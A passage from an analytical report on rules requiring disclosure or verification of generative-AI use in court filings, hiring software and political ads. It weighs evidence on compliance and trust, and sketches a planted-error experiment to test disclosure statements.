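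Some courts then considered rules that would bind everyone who appeared before them. In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, proposed a certificate much like Judge Starr's. *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the draft, which would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that they had reviewed everything it generated, including citations and legal analysis. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*, many lawyers told the court that the rule was unnecessary, and the court dropped it in 2024.

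Other courts still require disclosure. The Northern District of Texas, where Judge Starr issued his order, now has a district-wide rule. According to Yeary (2026), on a blog about drug and medical device law, anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading, and a judge can ask which parts AI wrote. A clerk who could check only some filings might use that heading to decide which to check first.

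Judge Wang's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, goes further. Every filing must state whether its drafters used generative AI, and all of them must sign. If they used it, they must also certify that a human reviewed the AI's text and that the cited authorities are real. A lawyer can therefore hide AI use only by signing a false statement. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in April that a court had rejected a challenge to what appears to be this order. One objection was that the order amounted to legislating from the bench.

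### From declaring AI use to checking the filing

In 2026, several courts moved away from asking about AI and towards requiring accuracy. The shift was clearest in Florida, where some local courts were adopting disclosure orders at the start of the year. The circuit that covers Miami-Dade County began requiring disclosure on 15 January. In February, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida (2026) ordered lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose any use of generative AI on the face of a filing and to certify the filing's contents.

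On 28 May, the Florida Supreme Court replaced these orders with one rule for anyone who signs a court document, in *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Signers already represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. From 15 June, they also represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a breach with a reprimand, costs or dismissal of the case.

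A companion order, the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), stopped local courts from requiring their own AI disclosures or certificates. The court called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit then withdrew its disclosure order, less than four months after issuing it, in *Administrative Order No. 26-24* (2026).

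Florida's rule applies whatever tool a lawyer used, so lawyers don't have to work out whether a grammar checker counts as AI. It covers false citations copied from an old brief as well as ones a chatbot invented. But because every signature now carries the same representation, judges can't use it to decide which filings to doubt. Any benefit has to come from lawyers checking more carefully before they sign, or from the threat of sanctions if they don't.

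New York's rule took effect two weeks earlier, on 1 June. It allows AI and does not require disclosure, but lawyers who use AI must carefully review the filing (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System*, 2026). Connecticut's judges adopted a similar duty that month. Lawyers and people without lawyers must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and may lose the case if they don't (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). Unlike Florida's duty, these two apply only when someone uses AI.

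A rule of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas originally required only people without lawyers to verify AI output. Since December 2025 it has covered everyone, because the court had seen a growing number of filings containing unchecked AI output (JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*).

The table compares some of these rules.

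| Court or judge | Date | Must filers declare AI use? | What must they verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, northern Texas | May 2023 | They certify either no AI drafting or human checks on it | Text that AI drafts |
| Judge Baylson, eastern Pennsylvania | June 2023 | Yes, for any kind of AI | Every citation, if they used AI |
| Judge Fuentes, northern Illinois | June 2023 | Yes, including the tool and how they used it | Nothing beyond existing duties |
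| Judge Vaden, Court of International Trade | June 2023 | Yes, including the program and the passages | That they leaked no confidential business information |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | In force by April 2026 | Yes, and they must also declare non-use | AI-drafted text and all citations, if they used AI |
| New York state courts | June 2026 | No | The whole filing, if they used AI |
| Florida state courts | June 2026 | No, and local courts may not require it | All legal authorities, whatever tool they used |

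The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since gone further than the Fifth Circuit was willing to. Its 2027 rules, published on 20 November 2026, take effect on 1 January (Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*). Lawyers and people without lawyers must confirm that a human has checked that every cited source exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the argument. RAPSI's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on Reuters and the court's documents, describes this as the first such rule in any federal appeals court.

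That list is more specific than an instruction to be careful, and it includes an error that Florida's new wording may not cover. A lawyer can give the correct name and reference for a real case but cite it for a point the judges never made, a mistake someone can find only by reading the case.

News reports leave some doubt about which filings need the Tenth Circuit's certificate. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the September draft, says the draft applied to documents prepared with AI. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) describes mandatory review of filings that use AI, but also a certificate covering all cited authorities. The certificate doubles as a disclosure of AI use only if AI users alone must sign it. A judge could then treat signed filings differently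 from the rest.

### Are the existing duties enough?

Lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a proper basis. Judges can punish those who skip that inquiry. A 2023 article in *Judicature* argues that this duty makes many court orders on AI use redundant.

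The article also argues that the orders could do harm. An order that covers every kind of AI might apply to the search function of an ordinary legal database, which carries no risk of inventing a case. Lawyers who describe how they used a tool could reveal their strategy. Some might avoid AI even though it could cut their clients' costs, and people who can't afford a lawyer might lose help. The article recommends instead a public notice reminding people of their duties, or consistent rules for a whole court, adopted after public comment.

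Its prediction that almost all lawyers would soon use generative AI also weakens the case for disclosure. If nearly every filing declares AI use, the declaration becomes as uninformative as California's chemical warnings. A duty to check citations does not become less useful as more lawyers use AI.

Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, objects even to rules that don't require lawyers to say whether they used AI. In her view, false citations show that a lawyer is incompetent, whatever tool the lawyer used. Lawyers misquoted cases before AI, and judges often excused the errors as slips because they assumed the lawyer had read the case. Black favors continuing to teach lawyers about the risks and to punish careless ones under the existing rules.

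According to InternetUA, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings, but that the court keeps receiving AI-assisted filings that lawyers have not checked. In an earlier case in that court, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit decision to support an argument she had already written, and it supplied a convincing case name and a made-up argument. Her filing cited seven nonexistent cases. Colorado Politics (2026) quotes her as saying that the citations "seemed accurate at the time" and reports that she had failed to compare the quotations with the decisions themselves.

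She already had a duty to check but did not. A certificate listing the necessary checks might have made her stop, since she would have had to state in writing that she had looked up each case, or she might have signed it as routinely as she signed the brief. The dispute between Black and the Tenth Circuit depends largely on which response is more common, and neither offers evidence about it. An experiment could give lawyers the same draft with planted false citations, ask some of them to sign a detailed certificate, and count how many errors each group removed.

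Judges who require disclosure have given reasons beyond catching errors. The Eighteenth Circuit's order said that transparency about AI promotes "accountability, fairness, and public confidence in the judicial process". *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, by Benjamin, a county judge, presents the Miami-Dade order as reinforcing lawyers' existing duties of competence and candour without banning AI. Judge Vaden wanted to protect confidential information, which a disclosure might do even if it never exposed a false citation. These reasons concern how lawyers behave and how the public sees the courts, not what a judge should do differently on reading that a lawyer used AI.

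A California bill described by ComplexDiscovery would require lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI in all documents they submit to a court. It would also bar any citation, whatever its source, that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. The verification rule would protect the court from a false citation even if the lawyer had found it without AI, and disclosure would mainly add the information that the lawyer had used generative AI.

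### Checking citations automatically

Ryan Walter thinks neither approach does enough, because both leave the checking to the person who failed to do it. In National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), he argues that another form to sign won't deter a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11. A court also can't discover that she broke a disclosure rule until she has filed the document.

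He proposes that lawyers submit a copy of every case they cite in an "authentication folder". The court's electronic filing system would reject any filing that cited a case missing from the folder. He thinks an invented case could never get through because it has no text to submit. He acknowledges that this would take lawyers more time and enlarge the court's records, but says they already have to look at each case and could download it then.

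Unlike a declaration, the system would check all filings, including those whose authors hid or forgot their AI use. It would also use none of a judge's time and would stop the false citation before an opponent had to spend money looking for it.

The folder might be easier to defeat than Walter suggests, though. A chatbot that can invent a citation can also write the text of the decision, so a careless lawyer could ask for the full case and file what she received. A system that only compared her document with her own folder would then find a match. Checking the citations against an independent database of decisions would close this gap, and lawyers might not need to submit copies of most cases. The court would still need a way to handle decisions missing from the database.

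Matching would also deal with only part of the Tenth Circuit's list. Software can confirm that a case exists and, with the full text, could search for each quotation, but deciding whether the case supports the argument takes legal judgment. A lawyer whose filing had passed the automatic check might feel less need to read the cases, and a judge might take "accepted" to mean that the law in the brief was sound. The filing system would have to make clear how limited the check was.

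### Counting fabricated citations

If the court rules work, fabricated citations should become rarer. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the main record of them, a public database of cases in which courts have pointed out AI hallucinations. In early June 2026 it listed more than 1,500 cases worldwide, including 54 in Florida (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). Walter gives the same total for the United States alone, probably from the same database, and dates more than 650 of those cases to 2026.

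In November, however, Henderson reported Charlotin's finding that such cases had decreased worldwide during the year. He attributed this to greater awareness of hallucinations and to better AI models. Henderson gives no figures, but the two reports need not conflict. The database's total includes every case since it began, so it keeps growing even when fewer new cases are added each month.

Based on Walter's figures, Charlotin was more likely describing a fall from a peak earlier in 2026 than a fall from 2025 levels. If 650 of 1,500 cases came in the first five months of 2026, courts were identifying about 130 a month. Even if the other 850, which came from earlier years, had all occurred in 2025, that year's average would have been only about 71 a month. For 2026 to finish below 2025, courts could have found no more than about 200 cases in the last seven months, or fewer than 30 a month.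 If the monthly number had instead dropped steadily from 130 in May to 60 in November, the database would still have gained more than 500 cases in that time.

The large total does not prove that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working", as Walter claims, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the rules. A fall in new cases would not prove that the rules had worked either. Charlotin says that lawyers had become more aware of the problem and that the models had improved, and both changes could have reduced fabricated citations even in courts with no AI rule.

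The database also includes only the fabrications that someone noticed and a court then mentioned. The seven invented decisions in the Tenth Circuit case might have gone unrecorded if the opposing lawyers had not looked for them and failed to find them. A rule that made people look harder could therefore increase the count even if it reduced the number of fabrications. Suppose lawyers file 200 documents with invented cases in a year and courts catch 20% of them, which adds 40 entries to the database. If a new rule halves the number of such documents to 100 but also makes opponents and clerks suspicious enough to catch 50%, the database gains 50 entries and the rule appears to have failed.

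The count could also mislead in the other direction. Judges who have seen many invented cases might strike them without writing about it, so the count would fall even if lawyers filed as many as before. Better models might also invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones. Those errors are harder to notice because a reader who looks up the citation will find a genuine decision.

Comparing courts that have rules with courts that don't would not solve these problems. Courts often adopt a rule because they have had trouble, as the Eastern District of Texas and the Tenth Circuit did, so these courts may have more fabricated citations to begin with. Lawyers also work in several courts, and one who learns to check her citations for Judge Wang will probably check them elsewhere.

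Florida's change in June would also be hard to evaluate, even though it took effect across the whole state on one day. The new rule removed the disclosure and certification orders that some local courts had, and it added both the statement about citations and an explicit power to punish false ones. Comparing the months before and after would mix the effects of all three changes, and it would rest on very few cases, because Florida had only 54 in the database after several years. Courts may also take months to rule on a document, so many of the fabrications that Florida's judges identified that summer were probably in filings that lawyers had signed under the old rules.

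## Do people disclose AI use when a rule requires it?

A disclosure of AI use can help readers only if the AI user makes it. In the earlier court example, the clerk lost most of the benefit of disclosures when a random half of the lawyers who had used AI did not disclose it. Economic theory gives a reason to expect nearly all AI users to disclose, even where no rule requires it.

### Why silence should give people away

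In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described how sceptical buyers can push sellers into revealing bad news about their goods, a process economists now call unravelling. Suppose five lawyers each file a brief, and the shares written by AI are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The more of a brief AI wrote, the less the judge trusts it. Each lawyer can prove her AI share at no cost. The judge knows this, and assumes that each silent lawyer has the average share of all the silent lawyers.

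| Round | AI shares of the silent lawyers | What the judge assumes about them | Who gains by proving her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 50% | The lawyers with 0% and 25% |
| 2 | 50%, 75%, 100% | 75% | The lawyer with 50% |
| 3 | 75%, 100% | 87.5% | The lawyer with 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | Nobody |

The judge ends up knowing every share, including that of the lawyer who never spoke, and no court had to order a disclosure.

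In the example, the process starts with the lawyer who used no AI, because she has good news and can prove it. Real lawyers usually can't prove this, since nothing in a finished brief shows that a person wrote every word. Lawyers who avoided AI therefore stay silent too, and a judge who assumed the worst about silence would be unfair to them. AI disclosure laws instead require a statement from people who did use AI, who have the bad news and, in the theory, are the last to disclose it.

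The theory also assumes that people know what they have to disclose, but a lawyer may not know whether her grammar checker counts as AI. Finally, it assumes that readers notice a missing disclosure and grow suspicious. But the Duke patients were about as satisfied with a message from an unnamed author as with one credited to a clinician. People who see labels on some pictures also tend to trust the unlabeled ones slightly more.

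A disclosure rule that many people ignore could make readers less suspicious of messages without a notice. Suppose AI drafts 500 of every 1,000 messages, and 30% of those carry the required notice. AI then drafted 350 of the 850 messages without a notice, or 41%. A reader who knows that AI drafts half of all messages, but thinks 90% of AI users obey the rule, would expect AI to have drafted only 50 of 550 messages without a notice, or 9%. With no rule, she would have estimated 50%, which is much closer to 41%.

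### How much trust disclosers lose

The lawyers in the example lose trust when they disclose AI use, but they would lose more by staying silent. Real AI users seem to lose less trust by staying silent. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, summarise 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

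Schilke and Reimann think people still expect human effort in writing and other creative work, so AI-assisted work seems less legitimate. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among people who often used AI themselves. The drop was slightly smaller among people with a positive view of technology.

*Unspectacular Feed* notes that the experiments found lower trust under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure, though a legal duty to disclose might have been expected to reduce the loss of trust. People seem to object to the AI use itself, regardless of why it was disclosed.

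Dibia (2026), reviewing earlier research in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, points out that disclosure in the experiments lowered trust whether or not people already suspected AI use. This bears directly on the unravelling argument, because if those who suspected AI use had already assumed the worst, disclosure would not have lowered their trust further.

### When it pays to keep quiet

The largest loss of trust came when someone else exposed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy, but that depends on how likely exposure is. Someone who cares only about keeping other people's trust will disclose if

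d < p × e

where d is the trust she loses by disclosing, e is the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and p is the chance that someone does. Suppose that disclosing costs a firm 18% of its investors' trust and exposure would cost 30%, a figure invented for illustration. Disclosure pays only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. If exposure also brought a fine that hurt the firm as much as losing a further 60% of its investors' trust, the threshold would fall to 20%.

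Many people will disclose anyway because they think it right, or because their readers don't mind. The penalty for disclosing could also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Dibia describes research in which people marked down AI-written text only when they believed it appeared among a mix of AI-written and human-written texts. Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could help the penalty shrink faster by treating AI use as normal. They also think the threat of exposure can make people comply with a mandatory policy if organisations enforce it strictly, with tools such as AI detectors.

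### Journals and self-published books

Academic publishing looks like a good place to test compliance, because authors declare AI use in writing and software can scan the papers. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of 816 academic authors had used language models somewhere in their work. Analyses of peer reviews suggest that reviewers used them for 6.5% to 16.9% of reports. Neither figure shows how many people broke a rule. Some conferences forbid authors to generate text, others allow them to polish it with AI, and some have no policy, so an author who declares nothing may be within the rules.

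Readers are unlikely to catch authors who break disclosure rules. Akpinar and colleagues recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, all of whom had used language models and most of whom held or were studying for a doctorate. They read abstracts of machine-learning papers, some written by the papers' human authors and others written or edited by a small language model. Participants who weren't told the source of the abstracts could not reliably identify it, although they were confident in their answers. Participants rated the AI-edited abstracts highest, so an author who uses a model to edit her abstract without disclosing it may benefit from the editing and avoid the penalty for admitting it.

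Software can detect some AI-written text that readers miss, but its accuracy varies. Akpinar and colleagues describe one study in which detectors identified most of the medical abstracts ChatGPT had written, and another in which both experts and the best detectors did only slightly better than chance on other text. Such errors distort any comparison of declared and detected AI use. Suppose authors used AI to write parts of 50 out of 1,000 manuscripts and declared it for 40 of them, so the true disclosure rate is 80%. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of those 50 manuscripts and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950.

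| | Manuscripts | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI use, declared | 40 | 32 |
| AI use, not declared | 10 | 8 |
| No AI use | 950 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 |

Of the 59 flagged manuscripts, 32 declare AI use, so the disclosure rate appears to be 54%. But 19 of the 27 authors who declared nothing had not used AI. A detector with no false alarms would not have flagged those 19 manuscripts, but it could still give the wrong rate if it missed text that AI had only lightly edited, since authors may be less likely to declare light editing.

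Mistaken accusations also hurt the people accused. In early 2025, the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student after accusing him of using a language model to write exam answers. Faculty reviewers had relied on similarities in style and structure. The student said he had used AI only to check grammar, and a detector could not have settled the matter with certainty.

The evidence from self-published fiction is starker, although disclosure in that market is voluntary. Dibia describes a study by Chakrabarty and others, who ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. Some of the books with substantial AI text sold well enough to displace books without any from the top of the rankings. None of them disclosed AI use to readers. False positives may have inflated the number of AI books, but they can't easily explain why none carried a disclosure.

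Dibia's own study suggests that being found out does not always do an author much harm. It examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% complained of AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as text copied from a chatbot or an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Half the critical reviews of one book cited AI authorship, yet the book kept an average rating of 4.1 stars.

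### Employers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that give software enough weight in hiring or promotion decisions. They must have an independent auditor test the software every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it. The audits give job seekers a figure, which AI labels don't. For example, if the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, women's "impact ratio" is 35/50, or 0.7. The city sets no minimum, but under a long-standing rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

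For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, starting about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

Those percentages are not compliance rates, because outsiders can't tell whether the law applies to a particular employer. The law covers an employer only if it relies on the software's score alone, weighs that score more than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to disclose it, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Other employers may have used no such software, emailed the notice to candidates, or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Researchers can therefore count only the employers that visibly comply, not those that break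 the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have treated groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. A poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Unravelling would require job seekers to assume that an employer with no published audit is hiding a poor result, but they can't assume this because the employer may have no software to audit.

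Enforcement depended on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints. Candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Even those who tried would often have failed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a New York State Comptroller investigation, published in December 2025, of how the city enforced the law in its first two years. When auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the responsible agency.

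That agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible problems. A company can therefore publish a disclosure that still falls short of what the law requires. Disclosures can also be hard to find or understand. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes research that found most complying employers had buried the information among other disclosures or written it in technical and legal jargon.

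The chance of getting caught, p in the earlier formula, has probably gone up. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a research division, with decisions by algorithm among its priorities. It will still be hard to measure whether more employers disclose as a result, as long as they decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

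### Political advertisements and social media

Researchers studying political advertisements can at least start with ones they know contain AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified 164 such advertisements in the American midterm campaigns by early September. Of these, 69% had no disclaimer mentioning AI, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. These figures imply that campaigns spent an average of about $550,000 on each advertisement without an AI disclaimer, compared with about $350,000 on each one with a disclaimer.

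The true disclosure rate was probably lower than 31%. The researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, so those necessarily counted as disclosed. They found others through news reports and by looking for visible signs of AI, but both methods could miss a convincing fake with no disclaimer. If they missed 100 advertisements without disclaimers, the true rate would be about 19%.

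More advertisements appeared as the election approached, but disclosure remained uncommon. By mid-October the project had counted 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the AI videos had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

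Much of this nondisclosure was legal. No federal rule requires political advertisements to disclose AI use, and *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026), written by two of the project's directors, connects the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that state rules have not solved the problem. The 69% figure includes advertisements that were not legally required to disclose AI use, though voters who saw them got no notice either. To learn how many campaigns broke the law, researchers would have to match each advertisement to the rules of the states where it ran.

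Social media companies can label AI-generated content even if its creator doesn't disclose it, but they miss much of it. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and others, who uploaded files containing standard signals that identified them as AI-generated. The platforms labelled only 61% of these files and often removed the signals after upload. Of the deepfakes that experts identified in areas of particular public risk, 33% carried a platform's label.

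Interviews with two creators for *Unspectacular Feed* suggest why people don't disclose AI use themselves. One made images for a finance and economics magazine on Instagram and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. This creator had never disclosed it, partly because the edits seemed too minor to mention and partly for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. The other remembered a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust an animation's colours. Both worried that a label would make minor AI use look extensive, and neither was trying to pass off a fake as real.

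### What a rule does to the work itself

Disclosing AI use can lower trust, which gives Californian clinics and European publishers another reason to review AI text, since a review can exempt them from disclosure. Rules that require disclosure regardless of review, such as many court orders, don't create this incentive. People who disclose could add that they checked the work, but in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trust still fell when a disclosure said that a human had reviewed the output.

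A detailed disclosure form might prompt some checking, since filling it in makes people review what they did. In one part of *Unspectacular Feed*, 15 creators each posted three AI-made or AI-edited images about a conflict between the United States and Iran. The form had room for their source images, instructions to the AI, reasons for using it and the areas it had changed. Some creators used the form to say that they were unsure about a source, which is useful for viewers to know. But the study did not measure whether creators checked more facts or corrected any mistakes, and a one-line notice would not require them to review their work.

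People who hide their AI use may remove the signs of AI without correcting its errors. The Amazon reviewers recognised AI from leftover chatbot text and suspicious author names, and an author can remove both without correcting any errors in the book. In legal work, an invented case can itself expose AI use, so a lawyer who wants to hide it has a strong reason to check that every cited case exists. She has less reason to check whether a real case supports her argument.

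Some people will avoid AI instead of disclosing it. Columbia News Service reported in 2024 that the New York law had led wary employers to pull back from AI hiring software. It is hard to know how many stopped using it and how many kept it but arranged their hiring so that the law no longer applied. Dropping the software would help applicants only if the employer's human recruiters chose more fairly than it did, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' choices.

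*Null Compliance* also warns that a duty to publish test results gives people a reason not to test. An employer that never audits its software has no damaging ratio to reveal, and the fines for skipping the audit may be small compared with the cost of a discrimination suit. A rule that only requires employers to disclose that they use AI doesn't create this problem, because they have nothing to measure. A rule that made clinics publish the error rates of their AI-drafted messages might discourage clinics from measuring those rates, unless someone else measured them.

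The moral licensing experiments described earlier involved advisers with a conflict of interest, so they don't show whether disclosure makes AI users careless. A nurse who adds an AI notice to a message might read the draft less carefully because the patient has been warned, or more carefully because adding the notice reminded her that AI wrote it.

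## What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful experiment would give professional reviewers a mix of sound and faulty documents and randomly vary the AI-use statement attached to them. It would record how many errors each reviewer catches, how much sound work they reject and how long they take. None of the experiments described so far did all of this, but a court, hospital or journal could run one that does.

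### Planting the errors

Journals have tested reviewers with planted errors for decades. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and according to *The Peer Review Process* no reviewer found more than five. In a larger experiment, described in *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, were sent three articles with nine major errors planted in each. On average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine, so a disclosure notice could help reviewers find many more. Such experiments are still rare. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials at journals, only two of which used manuscripts with planted errors.

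*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* shows how to prepare the material. Its researchers obtained permission from the journal and the authors, chose papers old enough that participants were unlikely to have read them, and put ten errors in each.

A court could borrow the method of Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026). *Who Checks the Citations?* took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and planted errors in half of them. The errors included citations to cases that don't exist, wrong names or page numbers for real cases, misquoted decisions, and misdescriptions of what a court had decided. Software that later checked the excerpts also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, so someone has to check the documents without planted errors too.

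A study that plants errors in documents should ensure that nobody acts on them. Law clerks could review briefs from closed cases, and nurses could compare old AI-drafted messages with the laboratory reports. Reviewers could agree months ahead to receive test documents among their ordinary work, without knowing which ones they were. Someone who finds a mistake in every second brief soon starts looking for them. Making errors as rare as they are in real work would reduce this problem, but each reviewer would then have to read many more documents.

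### What the reviewers would see

Suppose each law clerk reads 20 short briefs, ten written with AI and ten without. Ten of the 20 contain one planted error each. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that many label experiments use only human-made items, so they can't separate the effect of the label from that of the real source. The AI briefs should contain more of the planted errors if the court's real AI-written filings contain more errors than its other filings.

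| Group | Statement |
|---|---|
| No statement | None |
| Use disclosure, on AI briefs | "Generative AI helped to write this brief." |
| Verification certificate, on all briefs | "A lawyer has checked that every cited case exists and supports the argument." |
| Specific risk warning, on AI briefs | "AI sometimes cites real cases for points the judges never made. Compare each claim with the decision." |

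The certificates should be accurate, so lawyers could check the briefs before the experiment, and the researchers could then use only the errors those lawyers missed. All the groups would see the same errors, although these would be harder to find than average.

The preliminary check would also measure how many errors a certificate prompts lawyers to remove before anyone reads the brief, which matters if certificates make clerks less careful. Suppose clerks catch 50% of errors without a certificate and 40% with one. Without a certificate, 50 of every 100 errors get past the clerks. With one, 60% of the errors the lawyer leaves in get past them, so the lawyer must remove at least 17 of the 100 to keep that number from rising above 50.

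### Why whole sets of documents should vary

A clerk who sees disclosures on some briefs may check the others less carefully. The effect of a disclosure can also depend on what other documents the reader sees, as in the earlier finding that people rated AI-written text lower only when they thought human-written text was mixed in.

Suppose disclosures raise the share of errors a clerk catches from 50% to 60% in the briefs that carry them, but lower it from 50% to 45% in the rest. Comparing the two kinds of brief would suggest a gain of 15 percentage points. But if each kind contains half of the errors, the clerk catches 52.5% overall, only 2.5 points more than without disclosures.

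Researchers should therefore randomly assign whole sets of briefs to clerks. Some clerks in the use-disclosure group would get a set in which all ten AI briefs carry the disclosure, and others a set in which only five do. Comparing these clerks with the no-statement group would show how clerks treat undisclosed work when compliance is partial. Another version could put more of the errors in the undisclosed AI briefs, as would happen if careless lawyers didn't disclose.

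The same design would work for social media. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes mock feeds in which researchers can assign warning labels by user or by post. Experiments on live platforms capture more natural behaviour, but researchers have little control over what each person sees.

### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose clerks normally catch half of the errors and the court wants to know whether a statement raises that to 60%. The number of judgments needed in each group, where a judgment is one clerk's verdict on one faulty brief, is

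n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The shares of errors caught are p₁ (0.5) and p₂ (0.6). The value of z₁ is 1.96, which corresponds to the 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So

n = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 = 384.2

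or 385 judgments per group after rounding up.

That figure assumes that every judgment is independent, but a careful clerk will do well on most of her briefs. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clerks. If it is 0.1 and each clerk judges m = 10 faulty briefs, the required number grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

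The trial then needs 385 × 1.9, or about 732 judgments per group. At ten per clerk, that is 74 clerks.

Splitting the use-disclosure group by compliance makes five groups, or 370 clerks. Comparing each of the other four groups with the no-statement group creates four chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by four to allow for this raises the requirement to 104 clerks per group, or 520 in all. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the *BMJ* experiment had 607 reviewers, so a large journal could recruit enough people. Several courts or hospitals would have to work together to do so.

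Some of the other outcomes require a larger trial. With 74 clerks per group, the trial could detect a rise from 10% to about 17% in the share of sound briefs rejected, but it would probably miss a rise to 15%, which would require about 130 clerks per group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of errors caught in undisclosed briefs would require about 440 per group, if each clerk's undisclosed briefs contained five errors. The smaller trial would be a reasonable start, but it could not rule out harmful spillovers.

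A finding of "no difference" would also not rule out a small benefit. With 74 clerks per group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the statement might still have raised the share of errors caught by 5 points. The court should decide in advance how small a gain would justify the rule. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 406 clerks per group.

### Using changes in court rules

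A trial can show what reviewers do with a disclosure statement, but not whether a real rule changes what lawyers file. Courts have adopted their rules at different times, so researchers could use difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in filings in courts without a rule from the change in courts that adopted one. The restaurant studies made a similar comparison between Los Angeles and other counties.

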